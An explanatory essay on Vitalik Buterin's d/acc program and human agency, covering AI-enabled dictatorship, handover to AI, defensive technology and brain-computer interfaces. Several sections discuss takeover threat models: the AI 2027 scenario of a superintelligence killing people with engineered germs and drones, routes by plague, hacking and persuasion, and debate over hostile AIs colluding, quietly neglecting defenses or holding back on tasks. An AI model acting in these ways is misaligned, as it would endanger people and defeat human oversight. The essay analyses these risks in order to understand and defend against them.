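# Human agency in Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

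## What does Buterin mean by human agency, and what does he think threatens it?

Vitalik Buterin is a programmer and essayist who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum. He uses "human agency" to mean people's power to shape their own lives and, together, the direction of the world. Since 2023 he has argued that people should keep steering the future themselves, and that neither a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task) nor a small human elite should do it for them. He proposes to protect human agency through d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, and the "acc" for acceleration.

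Buterin set out the program in November 2023 in a long essay, *My techno-optimism* (2023). A month earlier, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto calling for renewed enthusiasm about technology built through markets. Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, read the essay as a fairly friendly reply to Andreessen. Buterin agrees that technology has done enormous good and that even a decade of delay does great harm, but he denies that the pursuit of profit alone will produce the right technologies. This also separates him somewhat from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technological progress, including AI, to go as fast as possible. The opposing AI safety movement feared that advanced AI could escape control or kill everyone, and Buterin took its main message to developers to be that they should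 stop.

The same month, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and refused to explain its reasons in any detail until employees threatened a mass resignation. OpenAI had given its board that power partly to keep the company from endangering the world for money. Buterin thought this safeguard had failed badly. He saw "far too many plans to save the world" that relied on giving a few people opaque power and hoping they would use it well.

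### Three meanings of agency

The word "agency" comes late in the 2023 essay, in a passage about superintelligence, where Buterin hopes for a future in which human beings "retain meaningful agency over the world." He means the agency of humanity as a whole. His examples are environmental changes that people debated, agreed on and then brought about. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol and, as he puts it, made it recover. Solar panels improved because decades of worry about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them.

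In a follow-up essay fourteen months later, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin turns to individual agency, which he splits into two freedoms from the liberal tradition. Negative freedom means that private citizens, governments and "superintelligent bots" do not interfere with our ability to shape our own destinies. Positive freedom means having the knowledge and resources to shape them. A clinic that is legally allowed to make a vaccine has negative freedom, but it also needs the recipe and the equipment to have positive freedom. This helps explain why Buterin cares so much about open-source vaccines.

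By 2026 Buterin was also talking about habits of mind. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, a podcast from Andreessen's firm, a16z, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discussed the risk of relying too much on automated systems, and why learning and thinking for oneself may matter more as AI improves. This widens the idea of agency considerably, because people with every resource and nobody interfering could still lose it by no longer thinking for themselves.

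Humanity's ability to steer its future can conflict with individual freedom, most clearly during Covid. Governments responded with the kind of coordinated, intentional action that Buterin admires in the ozone story, but this included compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates. People who refused the vaccine lost some negative freedom to a collective decision. Buterin sides with the individual in this case. He counts the mandates among the failures of centralized control and thinks the backlash may last for decades. He wants to make compulsion unnecessary. In *d/acc* he imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fizzles out because buildings filter their air, pocket testers beep when they detect the virus, and about 60% of people then wear a mask or, if they test positive, stay home.

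Nobody had the pocket testers in 2020, attractive as the picture is, and the hard choice is what to do until such tools exist. Buterin comes closest to a rule in a 2023 remark to libertarians. He told them that d/acc will accept government intervention now, if cultural pressure fails, to prevent much worse unfreedom later, though someone still has to judge what would be worse.

### Extinction

Human extinction would be the most complete loss of agency. Buterin argues that AI could cause it because of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Whatever a superintelligent system is trying to achieve, it will do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. The Earth is full of resources, and humans might try to switch the system off, so it would have a reason to get rid of us even if it bore us no ill will. Developers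 could try to give it the goal of loving and protecting people, but Buterin thinks nobody knows how to do this in a way that wouldn't fail in the first unexpected situation.

Buterin acknowledges that this is a speculative story with several steps, and he takes it seriously mainly because it has held up under more than a decade of scrutiny. He also cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5–10% on average. That figure averages guesses, so it is better evidence that researchers were worried than of how likely the outcome is. He thinks a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the worst climate change would leave islands of civilization that could rebuild, but a hostile superintelligence might not.

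### Permanent rule by a few

Buterin thinks that even AI that does exactly what it is told could leave most people without control over the future. He starts from a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away." Even a despot over a large empire can watch only so much, and has to delegate to local agents who bend the orders. Modern transport made distance less of an obstacle to rulers, which he thinks partly explains the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. AI could now remove the limit on how much they can watch. If OpenAI could serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, he reasons in *My techno-optimism*, then a political elite of 500, or a board of five, might use similar tools to repress a whole country.

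The other limit is that a ruler needs people to fight a war or crush a protest, and sometimes they refuse. Buterin credits such people with preventing nuclear wars and allowing the Berlin Wall to open. Robot armies would remove this check. He imagines a dictator who gets drunk, takes offense at something on Twitter and sends an invasion fleet over the border, all within two hours. Surveillance would also leave opponents nowhere distant to regroup, so such a regime might never fall.

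The political scientist Seva Gunitsky, in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), gives mixed evidence on how far AI lets a ruler do without people. He describes a Chinese system that cross-checked more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, so AI can ease the limit on a ruler's attention. But local governments began rolling the system back in 2019, under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. AI systems also need engineers, whom Gunitsky compares to Rome's Praetorian Guard. The ruler cannot evaluate their work, so they can delay an alert or change who gets flagged without being noticed.

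This weakens Buterin's claim that the human check "disappears completely," though perhaps less than it seems to, because a soldier who won't fire on a crowd protects the crowd, while an engineer who sells out the ruler to a rival may only replace one ruler with another. Gunitsky also limits his argument to the foreseeable future, and mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects the systems to run themselves soon. If that researcher is right, rulers won't need the engineers either, and the objection to Buterin's claim no longer holds.

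In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin extends his suspicion of a powerful few beyond dictators to AI companies that want to build superintelligence first because they consider themselves the good guys.

### Comfortable powerlessness

Buterin thinks superintelligent AI could threaten human agency even if it is friendly and no dictator owns it. When he asked people for a depiction of a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, by far the most common answer was the Culture, the far-future civilization of Iain Banks's novels, in which humans live alongside superintelligent AIs called Minds. The humans are healthy and well entertained, and could live forever, though most stop at around 400 years. But the Minds are completely in charge, which bothers Buterin. Drawing on a critique by Gavin Leech, he notes that characters who seem to be doing something important usually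 turn out to be working for a Mind. He doubts that a world run by friendly superintelligence could leave humans as "anything other than pets."

Some AI developers now describe much the same future as a plan, or at least as the best outcome available. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, encountered the idea in San Francisco as "handover", in which humanity survives and entrusts its direction to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Teslo had been in the city for three weeks, so the number is an impression, but some people clearly do hold this view.

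Buterin calls it "an incredibly unstable equilibrium" for a superintelligence to take orders from humans, as the ship's computer does in Star Trek. He suspects that the world of Star Trek is about ten years away from starships that fly themselves and have no hallways or artificial gravity. He gives two arguments that the arrangement is unstable, one about competition and one about persuasion.

The first is that wherever there is any competition, civilizations that hand control to machines will outperform those that insist on human control, because a human in command is far less intelligent than the machine and has less information. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a superintelligence. On this account, economies and states have served human interests because they could not run without human participation. Once machines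 do the work better, that reason disappears, and those who resist replacing people lose out to those who don't. Resistance is hard to organize because companies that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on shaping policy and public opinion. This argument is based on incentives, and nobody can yet check it against the outcome because the decisive stage is still ahead.

Buterin's own essays contain some of the best evidence against treating the competition premise as a law. One example is that countries stopped destroying the ozone layer, though this is weak evidence because giving up the offending chemicals did not put a country at the mercy of its rivals. Nuclear weapons are a better test because they confer real power, and most states still go without them. In 2025 Buterin grants that non-proliferation has worked so far, but adds that strategies of holding back "cannot work forever,"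 because whoever cheats gets ahead. Inspectors can look for the special materials and large plants that a bomb program needs, but it is much less clear how they would detect that a general staff had quietly started approving whatever its AI proposes. The premise seems to hold to the extent that keeping humans in control puts a country at a disadvantage and rivals can't verify that others are accepting the same disadvantage. One authority over all AI would end the competition, but it would also be the kind of concentrated power Buterin fears.

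Buterin argues his point about persuasion with a thought experiment in which you are a slave and your legal owner is eight years old. He asks whether you could persuade the child to sign a paper that frees you, given as many hours of conversation as you liked. He admits he has not run the experiment, but his instinct is "a strong yes."

Parents can protect a child from a clever adult because they are clever adults themselves, but humanity has no such guardians unless it builds them. This weakens the objection that the child in the setup seems to have nobody to turn to, whereas real children have parents and a court would throw out the paper. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes roughly that humanity build such guardians, by using AI to monitor AI and keeping the trustworthy systems far enough ahead that the others never become dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*,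 notes that Barak expects the present course to fail and has no good way to cap the pace of progress. Mowshowitz does not want handover either, but finds every alternative unstable or worse, except not building superintelligence.

The other assumption is that the slave wants to be free. An AI without that wish would never ask for the signature. Whether developers can build such an AI is the same unsolved problem that drives the extinction argument, so the thought experiment adds little here. It does show that legal authority is poor protection against a much cleverer party who wants to be free. Buterin's conclusion that pethood is "an attractor that is very hard to escape" depends mostly on the competition premise, which applies even to an obedient machine. He takes this conclusion seriously, so he prefers linking human minds with the machines to trying to command them.

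### Would a good life without control be enough?

Perhaps being a pet is fine. In a 1994 essay on the Culture, Banks described a society that exploits nobody, where human work has become something like a hobby and citizens are free to leave. A hedonist, who thinks a life goes well to the extent that it feels good, would find nothing missing. Philosophers who also value friendship or achievement can find those there too, since people still enjoy chess decades after computers began to beat them at it. Hardly anyone has ever steered the world. A medieval farmer had no say in the course of civilization, and a voter today has one ballot among millions, yet nobody thinks of either as a pet. Leech, whose critique Buterin quotes, concedes much of this. He thinks only a small number of people feel the need to be needed so strongly that they would give up the comforts.

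The moral version of the case is harder to answer. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity," once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned with their values. An essay from the research group Forethought argues that AIs are likely to be more virtuous than people and much better at making decisions, and that handing control to philosophically reflective ones would raise the odds of a near-best world. If so, insisting on human control means accepting a worse future for everyone.

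Buterin never claims that life in the Culture would feel bad. He says he wants humans in charge because we are "the brightest star," the one thing we know of that sometimes makes an earnest effort to care about the good and changes its behavior accordingly. This does not help him much against the moral version, because if reflective AIs made that effort more reliably than we do, his reason would favor handing control to them.

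Buterin could give a better reply, that a pet's comfort depends entirely on its owner. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, hold that the slave of a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could. Buterin's 2025 definition emphasizes interference, so it doesn't quite capture this. His language in 2026 comes closer. Blockchain Commons quotes him on the aim of "cooperation without coercion, domination or rugpulling," where "rugpulling" is crypto slang for suddenly taking away what others have come to rely on. Dependence also separates the farmer and the voter from the pet. Lords needed grain and governments need taxes, which gave ordinary people some hold over their rulers. People have no such hold over the Minds, which need nothing from anybody.

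Most people seem to share Buterin's reluctance. In *Rule by AI*, Koenfucius (2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll in which two thirds rejected a blissful life as well-cared-for "pet dogs" and six in ten rejected even a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm. A poll can't show that they are right about what would be good for them, and people raised in the Culture might well vote to keep it. But the people alive now would have to agree to a handover. Alexander's condition for one is that we determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned, and Teslo asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play.

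## How could defensive, decentralized technology keep people in control?

Buterin starts from the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy a technology makes it to harm others compared with protecting oneself. He uses "attack" for anything that hurts people's interests enough that they feel they must react, including scams and invasions. When attacking is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest rules, or to accept a protector who never leaves. People who can easily defend themselves don't need a strong protector, and free, local government has a better chance of lasting.

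Buterin's main example in *My techno-optimism* is Switzerland. Its provinces, the cantons, hold much of the power, referendums settle major questions, and many residents don't know who the president is. He attributes this partly to clever politics and partly to mountains that make the country hard to invade. He says mountains also protected the stateless peoples of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia that James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. He contrasts both places with the Eurasian steppe, where armies could ride in from any direction.

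These few cases were chosen to fit the idea, and counterexamples are easy to find. Albania is also mountainous, but for decades it had one of the most closed dictatorships in Europe. The French army invaded Switzerland in 1798 despite its mountains. Terrain that stops an invader can also protect a tyrant, as medieval castles protected their lords, and Buterin says in *d/acc* that he does not want this kind of defense. So who controls the defenses matters a great deal. The examples make it plausible that easy defense helps free communities survive, but not that it creates them.

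Buterin also argues that if computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers, and if vaccines arrive quickly, there is less reason to go after people who spread a disease. He thinks this matters most for decentralized societies because they are bad at punishing. He saw this in Gitcoin Grants, a scheme for funding public goods in which popular Twitter influencers ended up among the highest earners. Buterin proposed letting people pay to take money away from a project, and lots of people hated the idea. One funding scheme is weak evidence about human nature, but mob justice is a familiar example of decentralized punishment going wrong.

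### What d/acc adds to an older idea

D/acc builds on an older idea called differential technology development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Buterin credits the idea to writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He describes d/acc as a "re-branding" of it with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values, but this understates the difference. Someone who cared only about the offense-defense balance might approve of a government that prevented attacks by watching everyone all the time. Buterin wouldn't, because he also cares about who ends up with the power.

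In *d/acc* he explains what goes wrong when people drop one part of the program:

- **Without "defensive":** People who spread powerful technology widely may prevent the particular dictatorship they fear. But if the technology favors attackers, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and staying on top for good.
- **Without "decentralized":** People who accept central control for the sake of safety have to trust the center, which is often the source of the danger. Buterin notes that research funded by governments may have caused Covid, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne.
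- **Without "acceleration":** People who try to slow technology down give up enormous benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead of them.

The health organization's mistake is the better example because the origin of Covid is still disputed. It shows how one wrong authority can mislead the whole world at once, though decentralized groups also spread many errors about Covid.

### The four areas

Buterin divides defensive technology into four areas. Physical and biological defense protect people in the material world. The two digital areas are cyber defense, where reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is, and what he calls info-defense, which covers tools that help people judge claims when the attacker is harder to agree on.

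For physical defense, Buterin cares less about missile shields than about infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break. He argues that this breakdown would probably cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war, rather than the blasts and radiation. A town with its own solar panels and batteries can keep its lights on without a distant power station or its operator's permission. He also praises the satellite internet service Starlink for keeping Ukraine connected, but this is an awkward example because a single company owns Starlink and can switch it off.

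The biological work is the most developed, largely because Buterin has paid for it. His fund Balvi grew out of a windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency, in 2021. It is modeled on the water engineering that defeated cholera in the 19th century, which protected people without each of them having to do anything. Balvi has funded air filters and air-quality monitoring in India, Sri Lanka and the United States, and research on far-UVC, ultraviolet light that can disinfect indoor air. It has also funded vaccine projects, cheap rapid tests, masks, studies of Long Covid and of vaccine injuries, and a system that searches public data for early signs of epidemics. All the projects must be open source.

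Zero-knowledge proofs, one of Buterin's main tools for cyber defense, let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Suppose the organizers of an online vote want to admit only citizens of one country and keep out bots. The chip in a modern passport stores the holder's details with a digital signature from the government. The holder's phone can use these to compute a proof that it has read a validly signed passport from that country. The website checks the proof without receiving the person's name. The phone also produces a code that stays the same for that passport throughout the vote, so the site can reject a second ballot. Nobody needs to keep a central list of who voted. However, a dishonest government could still issue passports to people who don't exist.

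Buterin's favorite example of info-defense is Community Notes, which lets users of Twitter (now X) attach corrections to posts. Its algorithm favors notes that people from across the political spectrum approve of, so no editor has to decide what is true. If it favored the most popular notes instead, the larger political camp could use them against its opponents. The algorithm works best where the two sides can still agree on some facts. Buterin also likes prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, because the odds help readers judge how much a piece of news matters.

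### A pandemic without mandates

Some simple arithmetic shows how Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042 could fizzle out. Apart from the 60% of people who follow the protocol, he gives no figures for transmission, so the rest of the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtered air lowers this to 1.5. The outbreak still grows. Now suppose the 60% who wear masks and stay home when infected each pass on 60% fewer infections. Average transmission falls by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36%:

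1.5 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.96

A hundred cases now lead to 96 more, which lead to about 92, and the outbreak shrinks although 40% of people do nothing.

At 0.96 new infections per case, the outbreak would barely shrink, and if only half of people took part, the rate would be 1.05 and it would grow. Even at 0.96, the decline is too slow for Buterin's story, in which the disease is gone after two months. If each round of infection takes five days, new cases would fall by only about 40% in that time. But masks also protect the people who wear them. If those who follow the protocol are 60% less likely to catch the virus, the rate drops to about 0.74, and new cases fall by 97% in two months.

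So this approach can work if the filters are already in place when the virus arrives. Someone has to pay for them, and a government might well have to require them in new buildings. Such a rule is still compulsion, but it restricts people much less than an order to stay home.

### Could the defenses hold against a superintelligence?

A hostile superintelligence would study the defenses against it and look for a way around them, which a virus can't do with filters. A commenter on *My techno-optimism* objected that humanity might get only one try. People had years to notice smog and the hole in the ozone layer and could fix the damage with better technology, but they couldn't do that if the first failure killed everyone.

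Buterin's fullest reply to this kind of worry is *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025). "AI 2027" is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, a superintelligence secretly infects almost everyone with engineered germs in 2030, activates the germs with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though the scenario has cancer and aging cured by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in our buildings.

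He considers takeover by plague, hacking and persuasion, and calls each "far from a slam-dunk":

- **Plague:** Buterin guesses that better air could cut transmission fourfold, instant testing and quarantine threefold, and a stronger immune response by half as much again. Multiplied together, these come to a factor of 18. A measles case infects roughly 12 to 18 people where nobody is immune, so this would just about stop measles. Constant monitoring for unknown viruses would also make it hard to infect the world unnoticed.
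- **Hacking:** An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many holes. But if developers have such tools too, they can find the bugs before they release the software. Buterin therefore expects security to favor defenders in the end, and he admits that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among experts.
- **Persuasion:** People could have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. It could be somewhat weaker than the manipulator and still help. On a short timeline, Buterin would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers.

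Buterin doesn't promise that people would win against a hostile AI. He grants that a biological war with one would be extremely dangerous, and that the biological defenses he proposes don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones. He hopes an AI already in a strong position won't risk an attack that might partly fail. This is also the best answer to the "one try" objection, because a failed or abandoned attack would leave people a second try.

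In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) answered that the helpful second-strongest AI probably wouldn't exist. In his scenario, the leading companies absorb or crush their rivals, and nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. People would then be asking the attacker to build their defenses. It could visibly fund some defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it. But he accepted that a real conflict would be messier than the scenario, and that people could build more defenses if superintelligence took longer to arrive.

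Others in the same discussion disagreed about how much rival AIs would help. Abram Demski pointed out that even a thousand AI companies might train their systems with similar methods on similar data, so all the systems could go wrong in the same way. Lukas Finnveden thought that several hostile AIs might work together and share the gains. Tom Davidson, who was more hopeful, argued that one of those AIs might betray the others in return for a deal with humans, and that human experts could catch an AI holding back by comparing its list of the best defenses with their own. Kokotajlo doubted that people would ever agree that a missing project was proof of bad intent.

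I think Kokotajlo has the better of the argument about the late stage.

Buterin's reply requires a rival of nearly equal strength, but a system that its makers and the government already trust can keep rivals weak. In 2023, Buterin himself called a balance among many competing AIs "an inherently unstable equilibrium" because the strongest may pull ahead very quickly. Defenses that people install before one AI pulls ahead, such as air filters, keep working without that AI's cooperation, though a clever enough attacker would look for a weapon that filters don't stop.

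This makes the timing crucial. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, and predicted he would get stuck on who builds the tools against persuasion, and when. In Kokotajlo's timeline, nobody can build them until 2028, when the leading AI may already be undermining whoever tries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked in the same discussion why, before chatbots began encouraging delusions, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them. Developers may also find it easier to train an AI to manipulate people than to protect them, because it is easier to measure whether someone changed their mind than whether they did so for good reasons.

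### Telling defense from offense

Differential development also requires people to know which technologies are defensive. Buterin admits that any classification will be imperfect. He counts nuclear weapons as offensive and nuclear power as neutral, and notes that a technology's role can change over time. He compares "defense" to "freedom," a concept people find useful even though they disagree about whether high taxes reduce it.

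That reply is fair for air filters, which are very hard to use to hurt anyone. It is less convincing for software that finds security flaws, because the same program helps both a network's owner and someone trying to break in. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, describes criminals using AI tools that developers had made for "red teaming," in which friendly experts attack a system to test it. Whether such tools favor attackers or defenders depends on who uses them first and how quickly the owner fixes the flaws.

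Some protection also requires going after attackers. Buterin wants to "armor the sheep" more and hunt the wolves less, but Kokotajlo replied that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. Buterin had conceded much the same in 2023, when he wrote that nobody wants a world where everyone has to wear body armor.

### The cyberattacks of late 2026

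The offense-defense balance is now easiest to observe in computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. The network's designers had planned for likely threats, put the design through a security review and had not deliberately left a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

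The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start. The test shows that AI attackers have become very strong and that a careful human design review is no longer enough, but it can't show which side has the advantage, because only the attacker had an AI. A company could spend the same $50 to find the vulnerability first. A better test of Buterin's view would let one copy of the model repair the network before another attacked it.

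Evidence from real attacks is more encouraging about what defenders could do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, but that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. The attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and more cheaply. However, the agency can't count attacks that nobody noticed, and many of the attackers it saw relied on cheap open models, so their attacks are weak evidence of what the strongest systems would do.

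Defenders are gaining from AI too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. Buterin expects roughly this process to produce secure software. But a patch protects only those who install it, and the November attacks succeeded mostly against organizations that had neglected basic security measures. The evidence so far is stronger for Buterin's claim that defense is possible than for his hope that people will adopt it in time.

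Even full adoption of d/acc would not resolve Buterin's fear that competition could push a country to hand its decisions to machines, even one with clean air and secure computers. He acknowledged in 2023 that his four areas did not yet address "the big elephant in the room: superintelligent AI." To address it, he turned to the more radical idea of changing humans themselves.

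## Could people keep control of superintelligence by linking their minds to it?

Buterin arrives at this idea by elimination. In *My techno-optimism* he considers two other ways to live with superintelligence, a single AI project for the whole world and a balance among many competing AIs, and concludes that neither would keep people in control. He then proposes that people gradually merge with the machines, so that the superintelligence is partly human. This argument works only if the list of options is complete and merging passes the tests that the other two failed.

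### One project for the whole world

Many people who worry about AI want a single international body to build the most advanced systems. Buterin cites a proposed "multinational AGI consortium" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can). Some hope for a "pivotal act," in which an AI intervenes once to make the world safer and humans stay in charge afterwards. Buterin thinks a successful consortium would tend to become a minimal world government, and he doubts that people trust any particular institution with that much power.

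He tested this in November 2023 with nine polls, three on each of three platforms. He asked whether people would rather let one group monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everyone. The group was a company, a government or a multinational body, depending on the poll. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one.

Buterin admits that each poll was small but thinks the uniform results make up for it. They do make it unlikely that delay won by chance, but they don't help if the same sort of people answered all nine polls, and people who read Buterin's posts are probably keener on decentralization than most. The polls also offered the delay without mentioning its drawbacks. Someone would have to enforce a ten-year halt on every developer in the world, and people might trust the enforcer no more than the monopolist.

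### Many competing AIs

Opponents of a single project often prefer "polytheistic AI," in which many people and companies build many AIs so that none dominates. Buterin doubts the balance would last, partly because he has tried to maintain one in Ethereum, whose computers can run any of several programs called clients. If most of them use the same client, a bug in it can disrupt the whole network. The share of one client, Prysm, fell from more than 70% to under 45%, but Buterin says this took deliberate, coordinated effort and the market would not have done it automatically.

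The Prysm story also shows that such an effort can succeed. However, switching clients takes an Ethereum user little effort and makes the user's own money safer, whereas an AI company that gives up its lead loses a great deal.

A lead in AI might also grow by itself. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization with a podcast, Buterin explained that this depends on the kind of growth. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, one that is twice as capable as its rival stays twice as capable. But if more capable AIs also improve at a faster rate, the leader pulls away. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's capability *x* grows at a speed of *x*². Starting from *x*₀, it reaches this level after time *t*:

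*x*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*x*₀ − *t*)

If the leader starts at 2 and the rival at 1, then at *t* = 0.4 the leader is at 10 and the rival at about 1.7, so the lead has grown from 2:1 to 6:1. Real systems would hit physical limits that this formula ignores, but the leader might already have taken over by then. Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by a hundred and helps its discoverer find the next one.

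Nobody knows which kind of growth to expect. Buterin adds that even a stable balance among superintelligent AIs would leave humans as their pets.

### From tools to merged minds

Buterin's own path starts with AI as a tool. He would rather have something like Photoshop, where the artist and the AI take turns improving a draft, than an image generator that takes one instruction and does the rest itself. He also likes the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to split an AI into parts that interpret the world, make plans and carry them out, with people giving feedback in between. In *d/acc* he calls this approach building "mecha suits for the human mind," after the robot suits of science fiction.

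Buterin doesn't think tools will be enough. He expects someone eventually to build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, unless a world government can stop every small group with a few graphics chips from doing so. Nobody using tools by hand could keep up with such an AI. His next step is therefore the brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that lets a person exchange information with a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. He hopes BCIs will shorten each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and make it easier to get a computer to gather facts or carry out a plan. They might also help people convey their thoughts to each other in more detail.

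In later stages, which Buterin admits "get weird," he proposes improving the brain itself through biology and perhaps uploading minds to computers. An uploaded person could keep backups to guard against death.

Buterin thinks this path also helps with alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want. If people give feedback at each step, they have less reason to leave high-level planning to the AI, which makes it less likely to do something terrible on its own. The path also gives developers something to build. He told 80,000 Hours that a big BCI industry would have a financial motive to argue that AI separate from humans is the dangerous kind.

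Buterin wants a security-focused open-source movement to take a leading role, because these devices could read from and write to people's minds and some of the changes would be irreversible. His views on all this are fairly tentative. In the interview he said he "could be totally wrong" about the route and that people should probably explore about ten routes at once.

### Agents and implants in 2026

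The AI industry is building agents as well as tools. *Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces, describes AIs that write, reason, plan and "increasingly act on our behalf." The OpenAI models that broke into the British test network worked for hours without a person choosing each step. Companies want agents because nobody has to supervise them all the time, which gives companies a reason not to require human input at every step. Making users liable for what their AI does, as Buterin suggests, would give users a reason to supervise it.

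Brain implants have also improved quickly, but so far they help patients regain lost abilities. One user is a 45-year-old man with ALS, which has paralyzed him and left him barely able to speak intelligibly. Surgeons put 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech, and software turns his attempts to speak into text. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, averaging 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to set it up.

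When he repeated sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99% of the words right. In everyday use, he rated only 53% of his sentences as completely correct at the first attempt. The sentences averaged about 11 words, so with 99% accuracy per word, roughly nine in ten should have been perfect. If errors were spread evenly, 53% suggests about 94% accuracy per word. He marked strictly and could correct mistakes afterwards, but everyday conversation was clearly harder than the test.

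Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, has reported a higher speed of 75 words a minute, with errors in 5.8% of words. The company said in October that a participant with ALS had reached this speed in the first week, according to *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The result comes from one person in a study that plans to enroll about six, and the company has not described the task. In November, American regulators allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that the company has had more than 30 participants.

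These numbers are too small to settle whether the implants are safe over many years. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds that studies are small, sometimes count the same patients twice and don't follow patients consistently for long enough. A healthy person would also gain little from an implant yet. A comfortable speaking pace for a presentation is about 160 words a minute, more than twice the rate Neuralink reported.

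### Is the interface really the bottleneck?

Pugnet makes the current case for going further. AI keeps getting more capable, but people still direct it with keyboards and clicks, which Pugnet calls "the bandwidth problem." Pugnet argues that developers can constrain AI from outside for a few more years, but that only "alignment-by-integration," which couples human values and intentions directly to the machine, will last. BCIs would let people communicate with AI faster, and AI would learn from brain recordings what people want. Pugnet also covers objections, in chapters titled "The Unknown Ceiling," "Mind Reading at Scale: What Could Possibly Go Wrong" and "The Case Against the Case."

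A faster interface helps only to the extent that the interface is what slows people down. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an exchange with a computer takes 2 seconds and the person then thinks for 5 seconds. The whole cycle takes 7 seconds. If a BCI cuts the exchange to 0.02 seconds, the cycle takes 5.02 seconds, and the speedup is:

7 / 5.02 ≈ 1.4

Even an interface with no delay could not do noticeably better. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would still do the equivalent of more than 80 minutes of human thinking while it waited for the person to make each decision.

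Human thought may be even slower than it feels. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people act on about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For example, a fast typist produces two words, or about ten characters, per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

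Slow fingers don't seem to explain why people exchange information with computers so slowly. In one competition, a man memorized a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solved it blindfolded. He took in about 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second, before he made his first turn. Other tasks in the survey range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, while the senses take in around a billion. Musk has said that he founded Neuralink because "we have a bandwidth problem." Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well.

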